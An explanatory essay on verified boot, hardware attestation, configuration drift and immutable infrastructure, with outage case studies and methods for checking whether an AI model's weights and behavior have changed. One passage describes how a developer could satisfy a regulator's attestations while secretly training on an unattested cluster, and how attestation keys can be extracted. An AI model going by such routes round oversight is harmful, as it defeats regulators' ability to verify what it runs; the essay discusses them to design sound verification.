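Verified boot enforces the decisions of whoever holds the signing key, and on iPhones and consoles that is the maker. In 2010 Sony released an update that removed the PlayStation 3's option to install Linux, a feature it had advertised. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network. BuzzArena reports that Nintendo's terms now allow the company to disable a Switch 2 altogether if the owner bypasses its protections. These powers protect users from malware, but they also protect the maker's income from its store.

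Locks can also make repair and research harder. Microsoft had stopped making the Xbox One by the end of 2020, and CNews lists being able to replace its hard disk with a faster drive among the benefits of breaking its protections. Jacobs expects archivists to gain access to software that Microsoft had kept encrypted. Security researchers complain that the protections that keep intruders out of a phone also make it harder to examine for spyware.

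Verified boot need not stop owners from replacing the operating system, since many Android phones let them unlock the bootloader and install another one. Google's rules in the Android Open Source Project's *9.10. Device Integrity* require the user to confirm the unlock physically on the device, so that malware cannot do it remotely. Unlocking normally erases the owner's data, and the phone records its unlocked state in storage that reveals tampering.

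The law partly recognizes the owner's claim. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office reviews exemptions every three years. It exempted the jailbreaking of phones in 2010 and of tablets in 2015. It refused a similar exemption for game consoles in 2012, and in 2021 it allowed owners to get past a console's lock only to repair the disc drive. These exemptions protect people who jailbreak a device, but the legal position of people who distribute the tools remains unclear. India and New Zealand allow people to break such locks for purposes that do not infringe copyright.

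### Attestation

Verified boot controls what a machine runs, but it doesn't tell anyone elsewhere what that is. Attestation does, through a signed statement by the machine's hardware. Designs differ, but a typical one works like this:

1. As the machine starts, each stage computes the hash of the next stage and adds it to a register, a small protected store in the hardware. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register.
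2. The distant party sends a random number.
3. The hardware signs the register's value together with the random number, using a secret key that stays inside the chip.
4. The distant party checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker and compares the register's value with the one it expects for approved software.

If *r* is the register's current value and *h* is the hash of the next stage, the new value is

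*r*′ = H(*r* ‖ *h*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the hardware joins the two values end to end. The final value therefore depends on every stage and on their order. If an attacker replaces the bootloader, the register changes, and the attacker cannot feasibly find a later stage that would bring it back to the expected value. The random number prevents the machine from sending a copy of an old statement.

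Attestation lets others check a machine's state and act on it. Soha reports that since March 2026, Vietnam's central bank has required banking apps to stop working on phones that users have rooted, jailbroken or unlocked. An app can look for signs of tampering itself, but someone who controls the operating system can hide them, so hardware attestation is better evidence. It is also harsher on owners, who lose access to their banking app even if they altered the phone for a harmless reason.

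An attestation normally describes the software the machine loaded. If an attacker exploits a flaw in that software after it loads, the register will still hold the expected value. Someone who extracts the secret key from one chip can also sign false attestations on any computer.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in June 2024 for AI requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. The servers use Apple's own chips and boot through a signed chain like an iPhone's. Apple promised that nobody, including its own staff, could read what users sent.

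Apple puts the hashes of every software release for the servers in a public log that nobody can edit undetected, and it promised to publish the software itself within 90 days so that outsiders could inspect it. Before sending a request, a phone obtains attestations from the servers and encrypts the request so that only servers whose hashes match a release in the log can read it. If someone secretly changed the software on a server, its attestation would no longer match and it could not decrypt any requests.

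The servers delete a user's data after replying, and administrators have no general way to log in to them remotely. In October 2024 Apple released tools that let researchers run the server software on a Mac and offered up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws.

The log makes changes public, but Apple can still add a new release whenever it likes, and phones will accept it. If outside approval were the aim, phones could refuse any release without a second signature, for example from a regulator.

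An AI developer could use the same design to let customers check a model's weights. The attestation would have to include the hash of the weights file, and customers would also need to inspect the server software to make sure it could not alter the weights after loading them. They could then confirm that today's answers came from the same weights as last month's. When Claude Code's answers became worse in the spring of 2026, users had only Anthropic's word that the weights had not changed. An attested hash would have let them check, and a separate hash of any prompt stored on the server would have shown when the prompt changed. The developer could keep the weights private, although outsiders would then know whether the file had changed but not what was in it.

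Attestation would reveal much less about the rest of the developer's computers. A user of Private Cloud Compute needs to know only about the server that handles the request, but a regulator confirming that a developer had stopped modifying a model would need to know about every machine that held a copy. A developer could run 10,000 attested servers with the approved weights while it continued to train another copy on a cluster that sent no attestations. All the attestations would be true, but the regulator could not learn about the cluster from them. To rule this out, the regulator would need a reliable inventory of the developer's chips and a rule requiring an account of the work done on every chip able to train a model.

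The developer would also have physical possession of the machines, the advantage that helped Gaasedelen defeat the Xbox One. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel's server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Apple, unusually, designs the chips, issues their certificates, writes the software and runs the servers, so it could in principle certify a key held outside any chip and sign whatever statements it wanted. An AI developer that bought its chips from another company could not do this, but inspectors would still have to enter its data centers to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

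## Configuration drift and immutable infrastructure

A machine that passes every check at start-up may run for months, during which administrators edit settings files or install tools to investigate faults. They seldom make exactly the same changes to every server. Configuration drift is the gradual, unrecorded divergence of machines that should be alike. Engineers deal with it either through convergence, in which they keep correcting the machines, or through immutable infrastructure, in which they replace machines and never alter a running one.

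### How servers drift apart

Configuration drift often starts with an emergency. Chad Fowler (2013), in *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, describes an outage in which engineers get a server working again by quickly editing a settings file. They mean to add the edit to their official configuration later. Over the years, such unrecorded edits pile up, along with scheduled jobs that only one person understands. If nobody has ever patched the server, the administrators become afraid to try.

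Engineers still change cloud infrastructure by hand. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) reports interviews at a major cloud provider, where engineers skip the official process to fix incidents and tune performance. Trying ten values in a dashboard is much quicker than writing and deploying code for each one, and the engineers may never copy the value they choose back into the code. Drift can also occur without anyone making a manual change. According to *RIVA* (2026), a fault in a cloud provider's interface can create a resource with a wrong setting and report no error, and automatic scaling can change settings later.

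Missed updates have the same effect. Suppose an administrator sends 20 updates to 100 servers, and each update fails on 1% of the machines, perhaps because they are switched off or short of disk space. If the failures are independent and nobody retries them, the chance that a given server receives all 20 is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 82 servers end up as intended and about 18 do not. Those 18 have about 13 different configurations among them, on average, because they missed different updates. Yet each update reached 99% of the servers, so none looked like a failure on its own. After 69 updates, half the servers would differ from the intended state.

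Retrying the failed updates may not be enough. Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, argue that two machines can behave differently after receiving the same changes in a different order. They cite work on Red Hat Linux showing that installation order can matter even when packages declare no dependency on one another.

### Convergence

The first widely used tool for convergence was CFEngine, which the physicist Mark Burgess released in 1993. Puppet followed in 2005 and Chef in 2009. They work roughly like this:

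1. An administrator writes a description of how a server should look, for example that a certain package is present and a certain file has certain contents.
2. A program on each server regularly compares the server with the description.
3. If something differs, the program installs the package or restores the file.
4. When everything matches, the program does nothing until the next difference appears.

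Burgess (1998), in *Computer Immunology*, compares this to an immune system. In the example above, a server that was off during an update would receive it at the next comparison. An emergency edit to a file the description covers would disappear then too, unless someone had added the edit to the description, and the fault it had fixed might return.

*Evaluation of cfengine's immunity model of system maintenance* claims that a repair only ever brings a server closer to its ideal state. In practice, the description of that state is incomplete. *Configuration Synchronization* (2013), an article on Martin Fowler's website, suggests as a rule of thumb that teams describe the 5% to 20% of a server that matters most to them and leave the rest at its defaults. Each additional item takes work to write and test, and may interact with the others. Some of the undescribed software can change version without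 notice, because installation tools automatically select which supporting packages to fetch.

Unwanted additions are even harder to correct. If someone installs a file-sharing program on three servers, the tool will remove it only if the description says it must be absent, and nobody can list everything a server should not contain. Traugott and Brown knew of no organization that had made servers fully uniform through convergence alone after they had drifted apart, although they considered convergence far better than leaving the drift untreated.

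### Replacement

In 2012 Martin Fowler advised destroying and rebuilding servers at regular intervals, and called a server treated this way a phoenix server. The idea began as a joke about a certification service in which he and a colleague would physically attack a company's most important servers, then time how long the staff took to get everything running again.

Administrators can still alter a phoenix server between rebuilds. *Immutable Server* (2013), also on Martin Fowler's website, rules out such changes because any change to a running system introduces risk. Ten days later, an essay by Chad Fowler extended the idea to whole systems. O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits him with coining the term. He borrowed the idea from programming languages in which a value never changes once created.

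An update to an immutable server goes through these steps:

1. An engineer changes the base image, the master copy of the disk from which new servers start, and leaves the running servers alone.
2. Automated tests run on a server started from the new image.
3. If the tests pass, the operator starts new servers from the image and sends users' requests to them.
4. The operator destroys the old servers.

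Failures are easier to see when operators replace servers instead of updating them. If one of 100 new servers doesn't start, the operator is one server short and starts another from the same image. An in-place update that failed at the same rate would have left one server running in a slightly wrong state.

Some companies make it difficult to change running servers. A developer interviewed for *The Making of Cloud Applications* (2014) said that their team no longer put login keys on its servers.

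Netflix was an early user of immutable infrastructure, partly because it could start new servers quickly as demand rose. Containers made replacement quicker. A container is an isolated process that has its own files but shares its host machine's kernel, so it starts much faster than a complete virtual server. It starts from a container image, a stack of read-only layers that holds the program and the software it needs. Most developers build these images with Docker, from a recipe called a Dockerfile. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) cites a 2020 count of more than 1.9 million code repositories containing a Dockerfile.

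An AI company could treat the wrapper the same way by putting the serving software and the system prompt into the image. Changing one line of the prompt would then require a new image and a round of tests. This would have made the unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 harder to make. It would have helped less with Anthropic's 25-word limit in Claude Code, because that change had already passed several weeks of testing.

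### Tags and digests

Operators usually refer to a container image by a name and a tag, such as redis:3 for version 3 of the database program Redis. The publisher can move a tag to another image. IBM's *Digests versus image tags* notes that redis:3 once pointed to version 3.2.10 and later to 3.2.11. AI companies can likewise move a model's name to a different model.

A digest is the hash of the image's contents, used as its name, so nobody can point it at a different image.

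The difference matters when an operator wants the same version everywhere. Suppose ten machines run an image called shop:1.4. The publisher moves that tag to a corrected image, and the operator then adds five machines. Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, normally downloads an image tagged this way only if the machine does not already have one by that name, according to Kubernetes' *Images*. The ten old machines keep the old code and the five new ones get the new code, though all fifteen images are labelled shop:1.4. If the operator had specified the digest, all fifteen machines would run the same image.

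Even with the same digest, two machines may run different files, because a digest can refer to an index that lists separate builds for different processor types. A digest also doesn't cover anything outside the image, such as databases, settings and feature flags.

Nobody seems to have counted how often container tags move. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) studied a related case, the tags that programmers attach to versions of source code in Git, the most common version-control system. It compared successive archive copies of 45.5 million repositories made since 2016. Tags had moved 626,008 times, and in 68% of those cases the code had changed. Another 9.5 million tags had disappeared. Only 0.41% of the repositories were affected, but popular ones were more likely to be, and the archive misses any change that happens between two copies.

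Most of these moves were probably corrections, though the archive does not record motives. Attackers also move tags. On March 14, 2025, someone moved the tags of a component that many projects run automatically when they build their software. In one copy, Rapaport and colleagues found 346 tags pointing to the same malicious version, which printed passwords and other secrets into build logs. Nearly all the tags had been stable for at least 148 days. Developers who had chosen a specific version number still got the malicious code, and only those who had specified a hash were safe.

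It happened again in March 2026 to Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. According to a vulnerability record reprinted by OpenPrescribing, attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of the component that runs Trivy in build systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Expands With New Compromised Docker Images* (2026) reports that the "latest" tag on Docker Hub, the main public store of container images, also pointed to a compromised image.

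People keep using tags because they often want the version to change. An operator who specifies redis:3 receives the fixes in 3.2.11 at the next download, while one who specifies the digest of 3.2.10 keeps its flaws until somebody edits the configuration. GitHub, the largest host of Git repositories, has encouraged publishers to move the tags for major versions, but it advises users in its security guidance to specify hashes.

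Platforms have started to offer tags that cannot be moved. GitHub introduced them for releases in August 2025, but publishers have to turn the feature on. Docker Hub has a similar option. In *Docker Hub Immutable Tags*, Mikhalev (2026) describes how his release process had already published the version tags when Docker Hub rejected a further tag. The process stopped before the signing step, so users could download an unsigned image.

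### Checking machines that stay in place

Some machines are hard to replace, such as a server that holds a large database or a computer wired to factory equipment. File-integrity monitoring checks them for drift:

1. While the machine is in a known good state, a program computes the hash of every file that should stay the same.
2. The administrator stores the list of hashes where an intruder on the machine cannot alter it.
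3. The program recomputes the hashes at intervals and compares them with the list.
4. It reports every file that has changed, appeared or disappeared.

A monitor that covers whole directories will report the file-sharing program that a convergence tool would miss, but will not remove it. Traugott and Brown recommend treating any unexplained difference as a security breach. The administrator cannot know what else has changed, so the safe response is to correct the cause and rebuild the machine.

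The monitor checks files, not memory. Once a server has loaded a model's weights, hashing the file on disk would not reveal a change to the copy in use. An intruder who controls the operating system can also make the monitor read the original files.

False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Every approved update changes some hashes, so administrators have to renew the list each time, and people who receive hundreds of harmless alerts stop reading them. In *tfdrift*, Bhagvanthakur (2026) tested a risk-ranking filter for a related kind of alert, about drift in cloud settings. On more than 150 sets of Amazon cloud resources, it removed 73% of the alerts and kept 94% of the changes that mattered for security. Administrators would have missed the other 6%, and a single missed change can be enough for an attacker.

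### How good the evidence is

Most claims about the harm from drift come from practitioners. Traugott and Brown list unpredictable behavior, failed patches and security holes that stay open, and they estimate from experience and informal surveys that over 95% of organizations tested changes directly on the machines their users depended on. They also modeled the savings from full automation for a company with 300 machines, growing by 2% a month. Costs rose at first, and the investment paid for itself after five months. They did not measure actual savings, and Traugott had written one of the tools they favored. Their model also concerns machines kept uniform by applying identical changes in an identical order, rather than by replacing them. In its article, O'Reilly promises fewer failures and simpler operations from immutable infrastructure, but it produced the article with Luminal, a vendor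 in the field.

Researchers have tested the narrower question of whether rebuilding an image from its recipe gives the same image. Malka and colleagues took 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded in 2023 and ran them again less than two years later. Only 72% still worked. They could compare the old and new images package by package in 1,096 cases. In 70 of these, every package had the same version, and in half of the 1,096, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. None of the new images had the same hash as the original. Expert recipes did better, with 88% of Docker's official ones still building.

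*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) reports that 56% of 2,000 repositories with a Dockerfile produced an image, and that 2.7% of those images were bit-for-bit identical when rebuilt with ordinary settings. Better build settings raised that share to about 21%. Many of the remaining differences came from developers' choices, such as leaving log files in the image or not specifying exact versions of other software.

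Replacing servers can therefore make a thousand of them identical today, but building the image again next year will probably give a different result, because the packages that the recipe downloads change. Operators who need the same system next year have to keep the finished image, and public stores are unreliable for this. Of 3,620 images that Malka and colleagues traced to where their makers had published them, 2,079 were no longer available.

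### What replacement costs

Burgess objected to wholesale replacement as early as 1998, comparing it to replacing an arm "in order to remove a wart". Correcting one line of a settings file by hand takes seconds. If building a new image takes 20 minutes, testing it takes 30, and the operator then replaces 1,000 servers in batches of 50 at ten minutes a batch, the same correction takes more than four hours to reach every server. Larger batches would be faster but would leave fewer servers running during the change. Container layers save some of this time because a machine downloads only the layers it does not already have.

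These delays matter most for security patches, since every server keeps the flaw until it is replaced. One of the developers interviewed in 2014 called cutting a build from 20 minutes to 3 "a huge win". Broken recipes are a worse problem than slow ones. At the failure rate Malka and colleagues found, a team that left its recipes alone for two years and then needed an urgent patch would have to repair more than a quarter of them first. Frequent rebuilding exposes these faults earlier, which is a practical reason to follow Martin Fowler's advice even when nothing needs changing.

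Replacement also requires automation from the start. O'Reilly's article says that it works fully only where software can control every part of the configuration, which in practice means a cloud platform. A team that removes login keys from its servers also loses the easiest way to investigate a fault on one of them.

A new server that runs a large model takes longer to start because it must load the weights before it can answer requests. If the system prompt is part of the image, every change to its wording repeats this delay across the whole fleet, so operators have a strong reason to keep the prompt outside the image.

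## The state that immutable infrastructure moved elsewhere

Operators keep the system prompt outside the image so that they can change it quickly, and they do the same with other data. An online shop's servers need current prices, customers' orders and the password for the payment service, and few shops would build and test a new image each time a price changed. Immutable infrastructure stops people from altering a server, but the server's behavior still depends on what it reads while it runs. Much of the change has therefore moved to the places servers read from, and changes there have caused some very large outages.

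### What the early definitions left out

The people who proposed immutable servers acknowledged that some state would keep changing. According to *Immutable Server*, a rebuilt server's complete state comes from its base image, any automated configuration and "data". A footnote defines data to include databases, a running program's state, log files and configuration supplied from outside. *Embracing Immutable Server Pattern Deployment on AWS* (2016), from the online clothing retailer Stitch Fix, applies the pattern to everything in an application "that is not data". In 2013 Chad Fowler recommended immutability only "where possible".

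| Where the state went | What it holds | What can change while the image stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Databases and attached storage | Orders, accounts, users' files | Any server can add or alter records, and a disk can outlive the server that used it |
| Configuration services | Limits, addresses, prices | An engineer edits a value and the running servers read it |
| Feature flags | Switches for code that is already in the image | Someone turns a function on or off, for everyone or for some users |
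| Secrets | Passwords and keys for other systems | Operators replace them regularly, and keep them out of the image so that people who copy it can't read them |
| Data feeds | Attack patterns, quotas, lists of rules | A new file arrives and the program acts on it |

A feature flag is a setting that a program checks to decide whether to run a piece of code. Engineers can release new code with its flag off, then turn the flag on for 1% of users and watch for faults. Turning on a flag doesn't change the image's hash, so neither a digest nor an attestation of the image would show that the service now behaves differently. A program with 20 independent on/off flags has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, which is more than engineers would normally test.

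Several servers may also read the same data at once. In InfoQ's *Virtual Panel Immutable Infrastructure*, Chad Fowler compares servers to values in memory that several parts of a program use at the same time, and says the same problems arise. For example, while an operator replaces servers in batches, old and new versions of a program run side by side and must interpret the shared data the same way.

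### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how the router failed. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

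Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of the router, in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when it had filled a customer's order, and nobody retested the function. In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated the old function. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the deployment, and nobody noticed the omission.

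On August 1 customers' orders began to arrive with the flag set. Seven servers processed them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

While trying to stop the orders, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This restored the old program, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. Restoring an earlier version of a program is safe only if that version can handle the data now reaching it.

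Knight's eighth server was an ordinary case of configuration drift, and starting all eight servers from one image would probably have prevented it. But on August 1 the data reaching that server changed while its program stayed the same, because a flag in the data now had a different meaning.

Knight had already lost money through a change in data alone. After a weekend test in October 2011, one trading desk kept using the test data to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight tightened the controls on that system and added a check of the test data to a checklist. The SEC criticized the company for fixing only the specific problem each time something went wrong.

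### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors customers' computers for attacks. Falcon's sensor runs in the Windows kernel, where a serious error crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updates the sensor.

CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests on new versions of the sensor's code, then releases them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can stay one or two versions behind. The company also sends files of rules, called Rapid Response Content, that tell the sensor what suspicious behavior to look for. An automatic validator checked these files, but the company did not release them in stages, and customers could not delay them. CrowdStrike describes the rules as configuration data and says they are "not code or a kernel driver".

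In February 2024 a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule with 21 fields. The code that used these rules supplied only 20 values to compare with those fields, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The tests and the first few rules did not expose the mistake, because their 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

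On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The validator passed it because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. The sensors tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million. Customers who had deliberately stayed two versions behind received the same rules, and their machines were also vulnerable if they ran the February version or later.

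Microsoft's certification program had also tested the sensor with the rule files current at the time, so the certification could not cover rules that CrowdStrike wrote later. The rules were data, but a rule that makes a program read a particular place in memory acts much like an instruction.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google uses a program called Service Control to check every request to its cloud services against the customer's permissions and quotas. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), published by Ventrata, a company that relies on Google's cloud, reprints Google's incident report on a fault in that program.

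On May 29 Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The release went smoothly because the new code ran only if a certain kind of policy appeared in the database, and none had yet. On June 12 someone added such a policy, with some fields left blank by mistake. The database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blank fields, so it crashed everywhere, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

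Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an emergency switch to turn off the new check, and they finished applying it in about 40 minutes. But in the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google (2025) lists more than 50 affected cloud products, along with Gmail, Calendar and Meet.

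Google's report blames the new code for lacking error handling and a feature flag. With a flag, the engineers would have turned on the check gradually, starting with Google's own projects, and the report says they would have caught the fault before it reached customers. A flag could have prevented Google's outage, but at Knight a flag let old code run because the company reused an old flag for a new purpose while one server still held that code.

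### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites. Its Bot Management system judges whether a visitor is a person or an automated program, and it relies on a "feature file" of data for machine learning. On November 18, 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which then produced duplicate entries for the feature file, doubling its size (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare's systems sent the larger file to every machine in its network. According to the company's account, as quoted by Willison (2025), the software that read the file had a fixed size limit and failed when the file exceeded it. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames bot management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025) reports that the failure disrupted thousands of sites and services, including X, for several hours.

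Nobody had edited the program, and the feature file changed only as a side effect of the permissions change. A reviewer who looked at that change alone would have had little reason to expect websites to go down. Cloudflare could have caught the fault by checking the file's size before sending it out, or by sending it to a few machines first.

### Tested programs and untested combinations

A program's output depends on the program *p*, the settings and data *s*, and the request *x*:

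*y* = *p*(*s*, *x*)

Tests and staged releases check the program *p* with the data available at the time, *s*₀. When the data later changes to *s*₁, the program is the same, but nobody has tested the combination. CrowdStrike and Google both released their programs in stages, then sent the data that controlled those programs to all their machines at once. Knight fits this pattern less well because it also failed to check its code release.

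The mistake in the program can go untriggered for a long time. Google's had been in place for 14 days, CrowdStrike's for 142 days and Knight's for seven years. Waiting a few days between release stages would not have exposed any of them, because the faulty code did not run until the data that triggered it arrived.

These failures were partly ordinary bugs in programs that should have rejected bad data, and the companies did repair their code. But programmers can guard only against the bad data they think of, and staged release is meant to catch the mistakes they miss. CrowdStrike's validator was supposed to reject faulty rules, but it was built on the same wrong assumption as the rules it was checking.

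The four cases show that a program can fail everywhere at once without anyone altering it, but they are weaker evidence about immutable infrastructure in particular. Knight's outage happened before Chad Fowler coined the term, and CrowdStrike's software ran on its customers' own computers. Companies have also long kept settings and data apart from their programs, so replacing servers did not create this risk. Nor can the cases be used to estimate how risky a single change to settings is, because they are notable failures and companies rarely publish reports on the many changes that cause no trouble.

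### What replacement still gains

Replacing servers still removes configuration drift, which made Knight's outage harder to diagnose. The company's engineers spent 45 minutes looking for a fault without knowing that one server was running different code from the others. If they had started all eight from one image, they could have ruled out that difference immediately.

The state that remains is also easier to locate. An administrator who suspects a change on a long-lived server may have to search hundreds of thousands of files. On an immutable server, the places to check are the database, a few settings and perhaps a data feed. *Immutable Server* advises operators to keep each server's settings few and narrow in scope, and to test changes to them automatically where they can.

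Operators can keep a small settings file under version control, require a second person to approve each edit, and restore the previous copy if a new one fails. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty rules in 78 minutes because they were in a separate, numbered file. Withdrawing the file did not restart machines that had already crashed. About 99% of the Windows sensors were online again ten days later.

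Databases are harder to restore. If a shop restores yesterday's copy of its database, it loses today's orders, so its engineers usually have to correct the faulty records individually. Keeping the list of changeable things short does little for an operator if nobody reviews the changes.

### What the operators changed

CrowdStrike and Google both decided to release data more like the way they release programs. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups, and watches each group for crashes before continuing. If the first group had been 1% of the machines that crashed in July 2024, the fault would have affected about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Customers can also choose where and when they receive rules.

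CrowdStrike's build tools now also count the fields in each type of rule, its sensor checks that a value exists before reading it, and its engineers test every new rule instead of only the first of each type. Any one of these changes would probably have prevented the crash, but the staged release also protects against mistakes the company hasn't anticipated.

Google froze all changes to Service Control and stopped manual changes to policies until it had repaired the system. It promised to copy global data gradually, even where the business wants every region to match almost instantly. It also promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to let requests through if a quota check malfunctions. Letting requests through is sensible for quotas, since the worst result is that some customers temporarily exceed their limits, but it would be dangerous for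 a password check.

These companies had avoided staged release because it takes time. CrowdStrike sends out rules quickly because attackers adopt new methods quickly. If it released a rule to five groups at six-hour intervals, the last group would be unprotected against a new attack for a day. Google's quotas apply worldwide, so during a staged release a customer might exceed a new limit in a region that had not yet received it.

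### The parallel with frozen weights

An AI system with frozen weights resembles these tested programs, and its prompts, memory, retrieved documents, tools and safety filters play the role of the settings and data feeds. On February 27, 2026, a change to the settings of a filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models caused errors for nearly two hours. Google Cloud (2026) lists seven affected models, from Gemini 2.0 to previews of Gemini 3.0. Customers who had chosen an older model for stability were affected too, much like the CrowdStrike customers who had stayed two versions behind. Developers can borrow the engineers' remedies by keeping each version of a prompt, approving edits to it, and trying a new tool on a small share of conversations first, but these remedies will work less well for memory and retrieved documents. CrowdStrike can reject a rule with too many fields because it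 knows what a valid rule looks like. Web pages and stored conversations have no such format, and almost any sentence in them might change what the model does next.

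## Identical weights and identical behavior

A developer who promises not to change a model may mean that its weights will stay the same or that it will keep answering as it does now. They can keep either promise without keeping the other. According to Anthropic, the weights of Opus 4.6 did not change in the spring of 2026, but Claude Code, which used the model, got worse at writing code.

Two files are bitwise identical if every bit matches. Two systems are behaviorally identical if their responses to a stated range of inputs match within a stated tolerance. A file of weights does nothing until software runs it, so behavior is a property of the whole system, including the wrapper and the machines.

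Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same system can answer the same prompt differently. Turning off the randomness does not fully prevent this, partly because of rounding in the calculations. In a small study, *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent GPT-4o mini the same prompts repeatedly, and the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs.

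Testers therefore compare probabilities. They choose a feature they can check in an answer, such as whether the model refuses a request. If *p*_A(*x*) is the probability that system A's answer to input *x* has that feature, then A and B are behaviorally identical over a set of inputs *X*, within a tolerance ε, if

|*p*_A(*x*) − *p*_B(*x*)| ≤ ε for every *x* in *X*

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a system that refuses a request 90% of the time matches one that refuses it 87% of the time, but not one that refuses it 80% of the time. Testers usually compare averages over many inputs, which is a weaker check. If system A refuses one request 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and system B does the opposite, both average 50%.

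### Four combinations

Bitwise identity of the weights does not settle whether behavior matches, so all four combinations occur. Two 2026 studies supply examples.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes software from the company Pelloran that avoids rounding differences by running models entirely in whole numbers. Karim ran a small language model on an Apple chip and an AMD server processor, and its scores for every possible next token had the same hash on both. Converting the original weights to whole numbers produced a different file, but the converted model's top choice matched the original's at 509 of 512 test positions, and the three exceptions were near-ties. These are the company's own results.

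Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. Some versions learned from correct answers, some from subtly harmful ones and some from a mixture. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and operators can switch this off. Llama 3.1 8B answers directly.

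| | Behavior alike | Behavior different |
|---|---|---|
| **Same weights** | Karim's converted model gave identical output on two kinds of processor | After training on 75% harmful advice, Kaplan's Qwen gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off |
| **Different weights** | Karim's converted model and the original made the same top choice at 509 of 512 positions | Kaplan's Llama gave harmful answers to 0.4% of new medical questions after training on correct advice and 53% after training on harmful advice |

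Karim's two models match closely but could still word their answers differently. If their top token choices differed at random in 3 positions out of 512, only about 31% of 200-token answers would be identical. But Karim found no differences on the ordinary prompts tested, and when two tokens are nearly tied, either may be equally good.

### How many trials a claim needs

Comparing one hash of each file settles whether two files are identical. No such check exists for behavior, because nobody can try every input. Testers can only sample inputs, and the sample size limits what they can claim.

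Suppose a fault occurs with probability *p* on each trial. The chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is at most 5%, testers who see no faults can say with 95% confidence that the fault is rarer than *p*. They therefore need

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Testers need 2,995 trials without a fault to show with 95% confidence that the fault occurs less than once in 1,000 trials, and about 3 million to show that it occurs less than once in a million. If one fault turns up, the one-in-1,000 claim requires about 4,700 trials. Even a fault rate just under one in a million could produce almost ten faults a day in a service that handles 10 million requests a day.

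These figures hold only if the trials are independent and the test prompts resemble what users will send. Three thousand answers about medicine without a failure, for example, are little evidence of how the model writes code.

Comparing two low fault rates also takes many replies. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and notes that published rates of misbehavior in fine-tuned open models are often below 1%. Rewording one question many times does not produce independent replies. In Kaplan's data, answers to reworded questions were similar enough to multiply the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the number of replies needed by the same factor.

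### Telling a change from noise

Kaplan's method first measures how much an unchanged model seems to change. For each trait, such as whether a model declines chances to expand its own resources or influence, Kaplan used 30 questions in six wordings each. Each version of a model answered everything twice, and another AI model labeled the answers as safe or not. Any difference between the two sets was noise, because both came from the same version.

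Across 40 versions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points on that trait. The differences averaged close to zero, and only two of the 40 were statistically significant, about as many as we would expect by chance.

The noise determines the smallest change the test can reliably detect. With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect changes of roughly 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the trait. Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. A better AI judge would not have helped much, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

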